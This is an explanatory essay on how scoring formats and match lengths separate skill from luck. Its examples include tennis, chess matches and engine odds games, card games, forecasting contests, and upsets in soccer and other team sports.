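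*Monte Carlo Tennis* (Newton and Aslam, 2006) gives an example from the 2002 US Open, which Sampras won. When his opponents served, they won 65% of the points and more than 80% of the games, yet they took just 17% of the sets and lost every match. The first two percentages are high because servers usually win. Sampras won 73% of the points on his own serve, so his opponents won only about 46% of points overall.

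The last figure is less informative than it looks, since a tournament winner's opponents always lose. If Sampras has a 73% chance of winning a point on his serve and an average opponent has a 65% chance on theirs, the formulas give the opponent a 26% chance of winning a set and a 12% chance of winning the match. Sampras would have had only about a 41% chance of winning all seven of his matches, so luck probably helped him too.

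### Is nested scoring efficient?

A best-of-five match identifies the stronger player much more reliably than a single point, the format used in the 1 Point Slam. But it has far more points, 272 on average between equal players. Nested scoring is efficient only if it identifies the stronger player more reliably than a simpler format of about the same length.

Martín and colleagues find that length accounts for almost all of the magnification. In a contest decided by a majority of N rounds, the chance of winning the contest, plotted against the chance of winning a round, has a slope of about √(2N/π) at 50%. For 272 rounds this is 13.2, compared with 13.4 for a best-of-five tennis match. The formula is also accurate to within 5% for badminton, volleyball and table tennis. A player who wins 52% of points wins 75% of best-of-five tennis matches. The same player would win 65% of matches in badminton,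 where they average 93 points, and 64% in best-of-five table tennis, where they average 78.

O'Donoghue and Simmonds, in *Probability of winning and match length in Tiebreak Ten tennis*, found that the weaker player has a better chance when a single tiebreak to ten points replaces the traditional match. A player who wins 55% of points wins 68% of these tiebreaks, compared with 91% of best-of-three matches.

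Peña and colleagues compare the best-of-five match with formats that count games without grouping them into sets. They score each format by how close it comes to always choosing the better player, averaged over a range of abilities. The best-of-five match scores closest to a best-of-45-games contest in which a player must win by two games if the score reaches 22–22. If the players win 60% and 50% of points on serve, the better one wins 95.2% of best-of-five matches and 95.6% of 45-game contests. The best-of-five match lasts about 221 points and the 45-game contest about 244.

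The 45-game format takes much longer than a best-of-five match when both players serve extremely well. If each wins 90% of points on serve, a best-of-five match averages 287 points and the 45-game contest more than 3,000, because neither player can easily get two games ahead. Wimbledon had a similar problem in 2010, when its final sets had no tiebreak and John Isner beat Nicolas Mahut 70–68 in the fifth set of a match played over three days. Peña and colleagues therefore prefer the existing system.

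Chris Hope, a policy modeller at Cambridge, found that the weaker player wins more often under tennis scoring than under a single running count of points. In the running count, the players take turns to serve six points at a time, and the first man to 151 wins. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Quiet please* (2018) reports his results. When a man who is "strong" on serve plays one who is "exceptional", the weaker player wins 23.3% of matches under tennis scoring and 15.7% under the running count. For women, who win fewer points on serve, the figures are 26.7% and 23.5%.

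Part of this difference comes from length. Hope's count can run to about 300 points, a length he chose to match five full sets, but many best-of-five matches end after three or four. If the better player wins 52.5% of points, Hope's format lasts about 280 points on average. In Peña and colleagues' match, the players win 60% and 55% of points on serve, so the better player has the same average edge, but the match lasts about 255 points.

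The rest comes mainly from the serve. Nested scoring discards information, because a player who loses a game after several deuces gets no more credit than one who loses it without winning a point. It also saves points by ending games and sets early when one player is well ahead. Without a serving advantage, this saving slightly outweighs the lost information. Martín and colleagues calculate that tennis scoring then magnifies a small advantage 2% to 5% more than a single count of points with the same average length. With the serving advantage typical of men's professional tennis, it does so 5% to 7% less. Because servers then win most games, a few games and tiebreaks decide each set, and many of the other points hardly matter.

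The better player loses more of his advantage to tennis scoring when both players serve well. With the averages from Sampras's tournament, he wins 88% of best-of-five matches, which last about 240 points. If the match simply went to whoever won more of 240 points, he would win about 91%. Tennis scoring therefore raises the underdog's chance from about 9% to 12%. Hope is right that it helps underdogs in such matches, although his own comparison exaggerates the effect.

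A match that ended as soon as one player led by a set number of points, N, would be more efficient than either. Milanta's *Optimal Tennis Match* analyzes this format, which is the gambler's ruin with a stake of N on each side. Its slope is N, and it lasts N² points on average between equal players. With a lead of 13, the slope is almost as high as in a best-of-five match, but the contest averages 169 points instead of 272. Milanta conjectures that no other format can be more efficient. However, the calculation leaves out the serve, and such matches would be hard to schedule because their length would vary so much.

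### Winning with fewer points

Because tennis groups points into games and games into sets, a player can win a match with fewer points than the opponent, which would be impossible if total points decided the result. This can happen when the winner takes some sets narrowly and loses others heavily. A player who wins 7–6, 7–6, 1–6, 6–4 has also won fewer games than the opponent, 21 to 22.

Martín and colleagues examined 96,826 men's professional matches from 1991 to 2025 in which the players did not win the same number of points. The player who won fewer points still won the match in 4,530 cases, or 4.7%. Not all of these wins are upsets in the sense used here, because the player who won fewer points may still be the better player.

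Federer won 9 matches in which he won fewer points than his opponent and lost 36 in which he won more. This imbalance largely reflects how good he was, rather than poor play under pressure. He won more points than his opponent in 1,197 matches and fewer in only 232, so he had many more chances to lose with more points than to win with fewer. Even allowing for this, he won about 17 fewer close matches than his points implied. Once the calculation includes the serve, the shortfall is too small to rule out chance.

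The Italian player Fabio Fognini is a clearer exception. He won 49.4% of his points but 51.2% of his matches. Of the sets he lost, 18% ended 6–0 or 6–1, compared with 5% for Federer. He won 56.6% of the sets decided by two games or fewer. The points he lost in one-sided sets lowered his percentage of points won but led to few match losses.

### Are the points independent?

All these formulas assume that a player's chance of winning a point on serve stays the same throughout the match. Franc Klaassen and Jan Magnus tested this on about 90,000 points played at Wimbledon. According to Newton and Aslam, the results showed that a player who has just won a point is slightly more likely to win the next one, and that servers do slightly worse on important points. Klaassen and Magnus concluded that the chance of winning a point is neither strictly constant nor strictly independent of earlier points,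 but that the departures are small.

Small effects of one point on the next could still add up over a match, so Newton and Aslam simulated matches with much stronger effects. In one version, players were more likely to win the next point on serve after winning a point, and in another, after losing one. The simple formulas remained accurate even when these effects were fairly strong.

Matches won by the player who won fewer points provide another check. Martín and colleagues observed 4,530 of them, compared with the 3,892 expected if points were independent and serving gave no advantage. Including the serve raises the expected number to 4,306, which leaves an excess of only 5%. Some of this excess may come from players who perform unusually well under pressure. The researchers measured how much better each player did on *break points*, where the receiver is one point from winning the game,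 than on other points, and used this measure to predict matches from other seasons. For a given share of points won, an advantage of one percentage point on this measure came with 8% better odds of winning the match. But players typically differ by only about half a percentage point, so the effect on most matches is small.

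## Why is one game of chess enough to separate unequal players but not equal ones?

A club player will almost certainly lose to a grandmaster, a holder of the highest title in chess. Each side makes about 40 moves in a typical game, and any of them can be a mistake. That is usually enough moves to separate players of very different strength, but it takes many games to separate players who are nearly equal. Two grandmasters can play each other for weeks without showing which of them is better.

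### Mistakes per move

Suppose a player has the same chance of making a losing mistake on every move, and the opponent punishes all such mistakes and makes none. The player survives 40 moves only by avoiding a losing mistake on all 40. If the chance of a mistake is 2% per move, the probability of surviving is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. If it is 10%, the probability falls to 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A player who makes mistakes five times as often therefore survives about one thirtieth as often.

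| Chance of a losing mistake per move | Survives 40 moves | Survives 80 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% | 20% |
| 5% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

The all-rounds rule applies here, with each move as a round. Even a player who survives every move only draws, because the opponent never makes a mistake that would let them win.

The best chess engines (programs that play chess) are close enough to this flawless opponent that people no longer beat them from an equal start. According to Naphth (2025), in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, IBM's Deep Blue became the first engine to win a match against a top player at classical speed, where a game can last several hours, when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a later contest, at very high speed, in which Tang, a grandmaster, scored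 4 points out of 44 against an early version of an open-source engine, with one win and six draws. If the games averaged 40 moves, avoiding defeat in 7 of 44 corresponds to making a losing mistake on about 4.5% of his moves. Engines have improved a great deal since then. A person's best hope would be to find a flaw they could exploit repeatedly, as amateurs have done against strong Go programs.

A player's rate of losing mistakes also depends on the opponent, because a mistake loses the game only if the opponent exploits it. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) recounts how the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, was briefly in serious trouble in the tenth game of the 2026 world championship match. The champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, missed the right move and lost his advantage. Sindarov then got a slight advantage but could not use it either, and the game was drawn. The previous game, which ChessBase's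 *World Championship Game 9* (2026) calls the most error-ridden of the match, was also a draw. A top engine would probably have won from some of these positions, so the same person has a higher rate of losing mistakes against an engine than against a human rival.

The model is also crude because it uses the same chance of a mistake for every move. Players make more mistakes in complicated positions and when they are short of time.

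### A ceiling on skill

In tic-tac-toe, a child can learn in an afternoon to avoid every losing mistake, and can then draw against even the strongest computer. Once both players can do this, more skill gives neither an advantage, and a longer match doesn't separate them because every game is a draw.

Chess is probably also a draw with perfect play, but no person plays it perfectly. A player would have to make a losing mistake on fewer than about 0.3% of moves to avoid losing nine games in ten against a flawless opponent. Strong players come close enough to perfect play to draw often with each other. *Ludometrics* (2018) examined 65,053 games among about 13,000 of the world's top players and found that 44.1% were draws. It also found more luck in top-level chess than in top-level Go, where skill varied more from player to player. This comparison assumes that the two groups cover similar ranges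 of the top players in each game.

### Ratings and draws

Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's rating goes up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 91%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 28 gives 54%.

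An expected score of 54% could come from many combinations of wins and draws. Suppose the favourite wins 24% of games, draws 60% and loses 16%, a plausible split between two leading grandmasters. The model of mistakes per move produces these figures if the favourite makes a losing mistake about once in 200 moves and the underdog about once in 130. The underdog makes such mistakes about 50% more often, but in most games neither player makes one.

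The favourite's lead, in wins minus losses, grows by 0.08 per game on average. Its variance grows by 0.24 + 0.16 − 0.08², or about 0.39, per game, so the standard deviation after n games is about 0.63 × √n. The normal approximation then gives the favourite's chances in matches of different lengths.

| Games in the match | Favourite ahead | Level | Underdog ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 60% | 16% |
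| 12 | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| 14 | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| 24 | 68% | 11% | 22% |
| 100 | 88% | 3% | 9% |

In a 14-game match, the current length of a world championship, the better player wins outright only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take about 180 games.

Whether draws help the underdog depends on what would replace them. The favourite now wins 60% of the games that have a winner. If every game had a winner and the favourite still won 60% of them, it would be ahead after 14 games 69% of the time. Compared with that, draws help the underdog, because on average only 5.6 of the 14 games produce a winner. But if there were no draws and the favourite kept its average score of 54%, it would be ahead only 51% of the time. For a given average score, draws reduce the variance and so help the better player.

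### World championship matches

Organisers of title matches have tried many lengths. The first official match, in 1886, required ten wins, and Wilhelm Steinitz beat Johannes Zukertort 10–5 with five draws. From 1951 to 1972, matches lasted up to 24 games. Bobby Fischer refused to defend his title under that format in 1975 and forfeited it.

The next three matches went to the first player to win six games, with no limit on the number of draws. In the match that began in September 1984, Anatoly Karpov led Kasparov 4–0 after nine games, and then they drew 17 in a row. The chess federation stopped the match after five months and 48 games, with Karpov ahead 5–3 and 40 games drawn. Over their five title matches, Kasparov won 21 games, Karpov won 19 and they drew 104, so even 144 games provided hardly any evidence of which player was stronger.

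From 2006 to 2018, title matches lasted only 12 games. In 2018 Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana, whose ratings were three points apart, drew all 12. If each game had a 60% chance of being a draw, 12 draws in a row would happen in about one match in 460. If the chance were 80%, which is probably closer to the truth for those two players, it would happen in about one match in 15. Carlsen kept the title by winning three faster tie-break games in a row. The organisers lengthened the next match, in 2021, to 14 games, but in the example above two more games add only about two percentage points to the favourite's chance of winning outright.

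The 2026 match between Gukesh and Sindarov is also over 14 games. Sindarov won the fifth game after Gukesh offered a queen trade that led to a lost endgame. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) describes the offer as the first major mistake of the match. Sindarov also won the sixth, and The Express Tribune's *Sindarov pulls clear in World Chess Championship* (2026) described the two wins as a big step towards the title. The other eight of the first ten games were draws, so Sindarov led 6–4 after the tenth, on 6 December, with four to play (ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026)). By then Gukesh had made nearly 400 moves and lost two games, or about one game per 200 moves.

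Sindarov entered the match rated 2782 to Gukesh's 2710. The Elo formula gives a player with a 72-point advantage an expected score of 60%, which is exactly what Sindarov had scored after ten games. But that score alone is weak evidence that he is stronger. If two equal players draw 60% of their games, one of them will be at least two points ahead after ten games about 45% of the time. The ratings are much better evidence because they are based on far more games. Still, even if the players were equal from then on, Sindarov's two-point lead would leave Gukesh only about an 11% chance of at least drawing level in the last four games.

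People who test chess engines play thousands of games to separate engines of nearly equal strength. In *Further testing Leela-0.32*, Schröder uses 3,000 games for each pair of engines, which takes more than two days. In one such test, Leela scored 52.6% against Stockfish 17.1, another top engine. A 14-game match would be almost useless for detecting that difference of about 18 rating points.

### How many games does it take for skill to show?

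Courts in some countries have to decide whether a game depends mainly on skill or on luck, because the law treats gambling differently. In a 2009 paper on poker, Ingo Fiedler and Jan-Philipp Rock proposed deciding this by a game's *critical repetition frequency*, the number of games at which skill starts to matter more than chance. When that number is low, it takes only a few games to show who is better.

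The economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler took a related approach in 2020, using more than four million online games. They calculated Elo-style ratings for the players of each game and measured how widely the ratings spread. In a game of pure luck nobody can stay ahead, so everyone's rating would be about the same. Heidelberg University's *Research Skat and Poker* (2020) reports that the standard deviation was over 170 points in chess and no more than 30 in poker and in skat, a German card game. When the economists replaced every second chess game with a coin toss, the standard deviation fell to 45. Because the spreads for poker and skat were smaller still, they concluded that both games depend more on luck than on skill.

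They also estimated that a poker player one standard deviation better than the opponent needs about 100 games to have a 75% chance of winning more of them. (The university's summary has "75 per cent more likely", presumably a mistake.) The same threshold can be applied to the other games by converting each standard deviation into an expected score and using the majority formula, ignoring draws.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Better player's chance per game | Games needed for a 75% chance of winning more |
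|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | over 170 | about 73% | 3 |
| Chess with half the games decided by coin toss | 45 | 56% | about 27 |
| Skat | 30 or less | 54% or less | 60 or more |
| Poker | 30 or less | about 53% | about 100 |

According to *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021), backgammon and skat score the same on the economists' measure. Heidelberg University reports that Mau-Mau, a simple card game, involves far less skill than poker, and Go involves more than chess.

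These numbers describe a typical gap between players, so they don't apply to every pair. Three games of chess are enough to separate two players when one is a standard deviation better, but the 28-point favourite in the earlier example needs far more. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking for Popular Card & Board Games* (Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues, 2024) measured the skill in a game by how much players' results improve with experience. It ranked chess first and the card game teen patti last, with rummy and ludo between them. But in an elite chess tournament with 14 players, neither ratings nor the previous year's results significantly predicted the scores. The sample was tiny, and the players were probably too close in strength for it to show a difference.

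Forecasting tournaments can need even more rounds. The contestants give probabilities for a list of events, and the organisers score them when the results are known. A common measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always off by 10 percentage points.

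Suppose every event has a true 50% chance of happening and the weaker forecaster always says 60%. The perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on every question. The weaker one scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.26. The perfect forecaster's advantage is therefore 0.01 per question, while luck typically moves the weaker one's score by 0.10. The weaker forecaster wins the tournament if more than 55% of the events happen. MacKay puts the chance of this at about 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

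MacKay won his department's forecasting contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, with an average score 0.002 better than the runner-up's. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before we can be fairly sure he is the best forecaster, so he concludes that he was probably lucky.

### When the stronger side starts without a piece

In a game at *material odds*, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The missing material works like a stake in the gambler's ruin, because it lets the weaker player make several mistakes before losing. These games are a good test of how far skill can make up for a bad starting position.

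Ordinary chess engines play poorly when they start without a queen. They choose moves assuming the opponent will reply well, but then every move loses against good replies. A better approach is to set problems that an imperfect opponent is likely to get wrong. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduces a method for doing this. The engine searches the opponent's options briefly, then assumes the opponent will keep choosing among them in the same proportions as in that search, mistakes included, while it searches its own moves in depth.

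Joshi tested the method by having Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent. With the ordinary search, Leela won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions per move and 25% when it examined 20,000, because deeper search made it play more like a standard engine. With the new method, its win rate rose from 58% to 82%. Results from engines without such adaptations therefore understate what a stronger player can do from behind.

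Leela's results against people have changed quickly. David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, beat it 7–3 in 2024 when it played without a knight (Sadler). In January 2025 the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin also won a match with an extra knight, this time at classical speed. A forum discussion, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), describes the match as close. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world at fast chess, did worse in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. He lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9½–4½ with an extra rook, which is normally worth more than a knight (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He drew a still faster match with an extra queen.

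Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds programs, described a slower test in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Players rated from 1900 to 2463 started with an extra rook and had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess, which compares a player's moves with an engine's choices. Some players lost with an accuracy of 90% to 92%. In Kaufman's account, Leela usually wore down the rook advantage gradually until its opponent made one serious error that left the game close, and then won through the opponent's further small errors.

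Kaufman estimates that at this speed a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook and about 2600 with an extra knight. The knight estimate is less certain, since he supports it with a win over the top-rated player in Jerusalem, where only two games were played at knight odds. Many of the participants were teenagers or young adults who were probably stronger than their ratings, so the rook estimate may be a little low.

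More thinking time helps the person, because it reduces the chance of a mistake on each move. By Kaufman's calculation, Leela without a rook performs about 600 rating points better in blitz than in classical games. More moves in a game help Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes Kaufman's offer of 300 dollars to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. People needed more than 70 moves on average to win a game, and Leela often played for blocked positions in which they could not make progress without giving material back.

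Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games of the challenge, so Kaufman allowed a slightly slower speed. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, came out ahead at the slower speed, by 20–14, after a losing record on his first day. That score is only about one standard deviation better than even, so it doesn't show whether he would win a longer match.

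## Do underdogs win more often in low-scoring sports?

Underdogs tend to win more often in sports where teams seldom score. A soccer match lasts 90 minutes but may have only two or three goals, so a single lucky goal can decide it. A professional basketball game has about 75 baskets, so luck on any one of them matters much less. But sports also differ in how widely talent varies, whether they allow draws and how much a team gains by having the ball. These differences can hide the effect of low scoring or be mistaken for it.

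### The Poisson model of goals

A soccer team attacks many times in a match and rarely scores. Suppose it has the same tiny chance of scoring in every second of play, whatever has happened before. Its number of goals then follows a *Poisson distribution*, named after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. If the team averages λ goals a match, its chance of scoring exactly k goals is

λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!,

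where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). A team that averages 1.5 goals fails to score in 22% of its matches, scores once in 33% and scores twice in 25%.

In the simplest version of the model, the two teams' goals are independent, so the probability of any final score is the probability of the favourite's goal count multiplied by the probability of the underdog's. Suppose the favourite averages 1.5 goals and the underdog 1.0. The match has an 8% chance of ending 0–0, a 12% chance of ending 1–1, and a 26% chance of ending in a draw of any score. The favourite wins 49% of the time and the underdog 25%.

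| Average score | Expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Favourite wins | Draw | Underdog wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 48.8% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| 15 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 81.6% | 4.9% | 13.5% |
| 60 to 40 | 20 | 10 | 97.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

In all three rows, the favourite scores 60% of the goals on average, so each goal is a round that it has a 60% chance of winning. Only the average number of rounds changes, from 2.5 to 25 and then 100. A soccer match is therefore a majority-rule contest in which the number of rounds is also random, and the teams can draw if that number is even.

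The model fits real soccer well. In *Soccer*, Heuer, Müller and Rubner (2010) tested it on 20 seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. For each match, they estimated the two teams' strengths from the other 33 matches each played that season, then calculated how many goals each should average. The resulting Poisson distributions closely matched the actual numbers of goals, up to eight by one team. The main exceptions were goalless draws, which were over 20% more common than the model predicts, and one-goal wins, which were rarer.

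Heuer and colleagues also found that chance contributes a variance of about 3 to the goal difference in a match, roughly seven times the 0.44 or so contributed by differences in team strength. They found no measurable sign that teams have good and bad days beyond this chance variation. A strong team that commentators say played badly may often just have been unlucky.

We can use the same figures to test the effect of length while keeping the sport and the teams the same. After one match, only about 7% of the variation in teams' goal differences reflects real strength. After 17 matches the share is about 55%, and after 33 it is 71%. An earlier study, *Fitness, chance, and myths* (Heuer and Rubner, 2008), supports the 17-match figure. It found a correlation of 0.55 between a team's goal differences in the two halves of a season, compared with 0.49 for league points. Goal difference in the first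 half of a season also predicted points in the second half better than first-half points did. A 6–0 win earns the same points as a 1–0 win, so a points table loses information, much as tennis scoring does by grouping points into games.

### Did the better team win?

Skinner and Freeman (2009), in *Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?*, treated a match as an experiment to find out which team is better on the day, and asked how often the final score gives the wrong answer. They started by assuming that any average number of goals was equally likely for either team, then used the Poisson model and Bayes' theorem to infer the teams' strengths from the score.

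Their method is equivalent to tossing a fair coin one more time than there were goals in the match. The chance that the weaker team won equals the chance of getting more heads than the winner scored goals. After a 1–0 result, this means two heads in two tosses, or 25%. The chance is 31% after 2–1, 12.5% after 2–0 and about 6% after 3–0. A team therefore has to win by three or four goals before we can be 90% confident that it was better. Only 5 of the 64 matches at the 2006 World Cup met that standard.

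The starting assumption allows for teams that average hundreds of goals. Skinner and Freeman found that a misleading result is more likely with a realistic range of strengths. But people usually know something about the teams beforehand, and if a strong favourite wins 1–0, the chance that the weaker team won is well below 25%.

One way to check the calculation is to look for circular results in World Cup groups, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Among trios of teams with no draws, this would never happen if the better team always won, and would happen a quarter of the time if results were random. Of 147 such trios, 17 were circular, or 12%. The model predicted 23 or 24, give or take about five, so real results were slightly more consistent than it implies, though the difference could easily be chance.

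### Comparing leagues

Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, in *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, counted upsets in more than 300,000 games from five leagues, going back to 1888 for English soccer and ending in 2005. They counted a game as an upset if the team with the worse record on the day won, and a draw as half an upset. The upset frequency was 45.2% in soccer, 44.1% in baseball, 41.4% in ice hockey, 36.5% in basketball and 36.4% in American football.

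A team's record is only a rough guide to its strength, especially early in a season, so some of these upsets were wins by the better team. This seems to have little effect on the upset frequencies, which changed by less than 0.7 percentage points on average when Ben-Naim and colleagues dropped the first half of every season. Ignoring draws changed them by at most two percentage points.

Betting odds identify the better team more directly, because they reflect injuries, recent form and which team is at home. For *How Often Does the Best Team Win?* (2018), Lopez, Matthews and Baumer collected odds for more than 55,000 games in the four big North American leagues between 2006 and 2016. They removed the bookmaker's margin by dividing each team's implied chance of winning by the total for both teams. For example, implied chances of 55.9% and 46.1% add up to 102%, so they become 54.8% and 45.2%.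 The adjusted probabilities agreed well with the actual results.

The researchers then estimated every team's strength week by week and simulated games between randomly chosen teams on neutral ground. The better team had a 67% chance of winning the typical basketball game, compared with 64% in American football, 57% in hockey and 56% in baseball. It had more than a 75% chance in about 27% of basketball games, but in hardly any baseball or hockey games.

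| Sport | Upsets, judged by current record | Better team's median chance, judged by odds | Spread of team strength (baseball = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 45.2% | not covered | not covered |
| Baseball | 44.1% | 56% | 1 |
| Ice hockey | 41.4% | 57% | 1.3 |
| American football | 36.4% | 64% | 3.1 |
| Basketball | 36.5% | 67% | 3.6 |

The two methods agree well. In baseball, for instance, both put the underdog's chance at about 44%.

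Lopez and colleagues also estimated that, in a 16-team tournament, baseball's play-off series would need to be about 75 games long, instead of seven, to favour strong teams as much as basketball's do. The formula for the majority rule gives a similar answer. A team that wins 67% of its games wins 83% of best-of-seven series, and a team that wins 56% of its games needs a series of about 63 games to have the same chance.

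Lopez and colleagues measured strength by a team's odds of winning a game, and the same superiority produces better odds in a game with more rounds. The last column of the table therefore doesn't show by itself that basketball teams are much less equal than baseball teams. Baseball teams score about nine runs a game between them. If each run is a round, a 56% chance of winning implies an edge of about 2.5 percentage points per run. In basketball, a 67% chance over 75 baskets implies about the same edge per basket. On this very rough calculation, the better team is equally superior in both sports, and basketball is more predictable because it has more rounds.

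The calculation is rough partly because runs tend to come in bunches, so nine runs count as fewer than nine independent rounds. Baseball also has its own source of variation, because teams rotate their starting pitchers, who have a large influence on the game. The better team over a season may therefore be the weaker one on a given day.

American football fits the theory less well. The two teams together score only eight or nine times a game, about as often as baseball teams score runs, yet upsets are as rare as in basketball. One likely reason is that a score usually comes at the end of a long advance up the field. A game has well over a hundred plays, and the ground a team gains on one play still counts on the next, so the number of scores understates the number of rounds.

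### Why water polo matches soccer

The widest comparison includes results that seem to contradict the theory. In *Why is soccer so popular*, Vicente, Alleck and colleagues (2024) examined the main international men's tournaments in 12 team sports. They ranked the countries in each sport by their results at earlier tournaments and called a team weak if it ranked well below its opponent. Their *underdog achievement score* is the share of matches that the weak team won or drew.

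| Sport | Underdog achievement score |
|---|---|
| Water polo | 0.37 |
| Soccer | 0.36 |
| Field hockey | 0.31 |
| Ice hockey | 0.30 |
| Basketball | 0.25 |
| Volleyball | 0.22 |
| Handball | 0.21 |
| Futsal (indoor soccer) | 0.17 |
| Cricket | 0.15 |
| Lacrosse | 0.08 |
| Rugby | 0.07 |
| Roller hockey | 0.05 |

As expected, soccer is among the sports with the most upsets, and so are field hockey and ice hockey. But water polo teams often score ten goals each, and their underdogs did as well as soccer's. In roller hockey, which has far fewer goals than basketball has baskets, underdogs hardly ever won. Across the 12 sports, those with rarer scoring had slightly fewer upsets, the opposite of what Vicente and colleagues had expected. They suggest that factors with a negative correlation have a weaker influence on randomness than the others, but this is unconvincing because it would mean that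 no result could count against a factor.

A better explanation is that the sports differ in other ways, most importantly in the spread of talent. A handful of countries have long dominated roller hockey, and when one of them meets a beginner, the gap is so large that the stronger team is very likely to win even a short contest. Water polo's World Cup was a small tournament for leading nations. The typical gap between opponents was 2.5 places in the ranking, compared with seven in soccer, and Vicente and colleagues used these figures as the thresholds for calling a team weak. A "weak" water polo team could therefore be only three places below its opponent, while a weak soccer team had to be more than seven places below.

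Counting a draw as a success for the underdog inflates the score of any sport in which draws are common, and draws are most common in sports with few goals. In the example where the favorite averages 1.5 goals and the underdog 1.0, the underdog wins 25% of the time but wins or draws 51% of the time. When the averages are 60 and 40, the two figures are 2.0% and 2.5%. Soccer's score in the table is therefore inflated, which makes water polo's high score more striking.

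The results also depend on how the underdog is chosen. The table weights all earlier tournaments equally. When Vicente and colleagues used only the most recent one, soccer's score fell from 0.36 to 0.22 and basketball's from 0.25 to 0.16. Older results can give a high ranking to countries that have since declined, so their defeats look like upsets. Water polo's score fell only from 0.37 to 0.32, which put it well ahead of soccer.

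Possession, or control of the ball, is harder to measure. In basketball and water polo, teams more or less take turns attacking, because the ball usually goes to the other side after a score and a clock limits each attack. This gives them nearly equal numbers of attempts, which removes one source of luck. If two teams attack 100 times each and score on 60% and 40% of their attempts, the better team wins 99.8% of the time, compared with 97.5% under the Poisson model with the same average scores. In soccer, a team can have the ball for most of the match and gain very little from it.

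Vicente and colleagues included possession among their 14 factors, and sports with less of it had more upsets. However, they defined possession as playing time divided by the number of players on the field, which does not measure how much a team gains from having the ball. They measured scoring as goals or points per minute, but the theory is about the number of rounds in a whole match. Their measure also counts a single basket as two or three points. With 14 factors and only 12 sports, some misleading correlations are almost inevitable.

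The international comparison is therefore weak evidence against the theory. It does show that the number of goals predicts upsets poorly if we know nothing about the teams. A low-scoring sport with huge differences in talent can be more predictable than a high-scoring sport with evenly matched teams.

### Knockouts and leagues

The format of a competition can add to the effect of short matches or offset it. A team can lose several games in a league and still finish first, but it has to win every round to win a knockout tournament.

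*Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) compares knockouts and leagues using a simple model in which the weaker team has the same chance of winning every game. If that chance is 40%, the best of 16 teams wins a knockout 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and the worst wins 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). Each time the knockout field doubles, the worst team's chance is multiplied by 0.4. In a league, its chance shrinks much faster, by a roughly constant factor for every team added, because it would have to be lucky over a whole season.

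A knockout between 16 teams takes 15 games, while a league in which they all meet twice takes 240. In simulations, the top four teams were more likely to win the league than the knockout, and the reverse was true for the other twelve. The model overstates the weakest teams' chances, though, because it gives them the same 40% chance of winning against the best team as against one nearly equal to them.

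A long season can make up for unpredictable games. Ben-Naim and colleagues estimated how often the best team finishes with the best record in each North American league. The figure is 31% in baseball, which has very random results and 162 games a season, and 30% in American football, which had much more predictable results and 16 games. It is 32% in hockey and 45% in basketball. Baseball needs about ten times as many games as American football to identify its best team equally well.

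Even a full league season is too short to make the best team's victory certain. The number of games needed grows with the cube of the number of teams, so doubling the teams requires eight times as many games. Ben-Naim and colleagues propose reducing the total with a short preliminary stage that eliminates most teams, followed by a long league among the survivors. With ten teams, this takes less than a tenth as many games. The soccer World Cup also begins with a preliminary stage, but then decides the winner through single matches.

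Skinner and Freeman estimated that a World Cup knockout match sends the weaker team through 27% of the time on average, treating penalty shoot-outs as nearly random. A team that reaches the last 16 must win four such matches to take the cup, so the best team's chance from there is about 0.73⁴, or 28%. This calculation assumes the same risk against every opponent, and a team far better than the rest would have a higher chance.

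### The 2026 World Cup

The 2026 men's World Cup, the first with 48 teams, had 308 goals in 104 matches, or 2.96 a match. Spain won it by beating Argentina 1–0 after extra time. According to Reuters' *Ten takeaways from the 2026 World Cup* (2026), the four semi-finalists, Argentina, Spain, France and England, were the four highest-ranked teams in the world.

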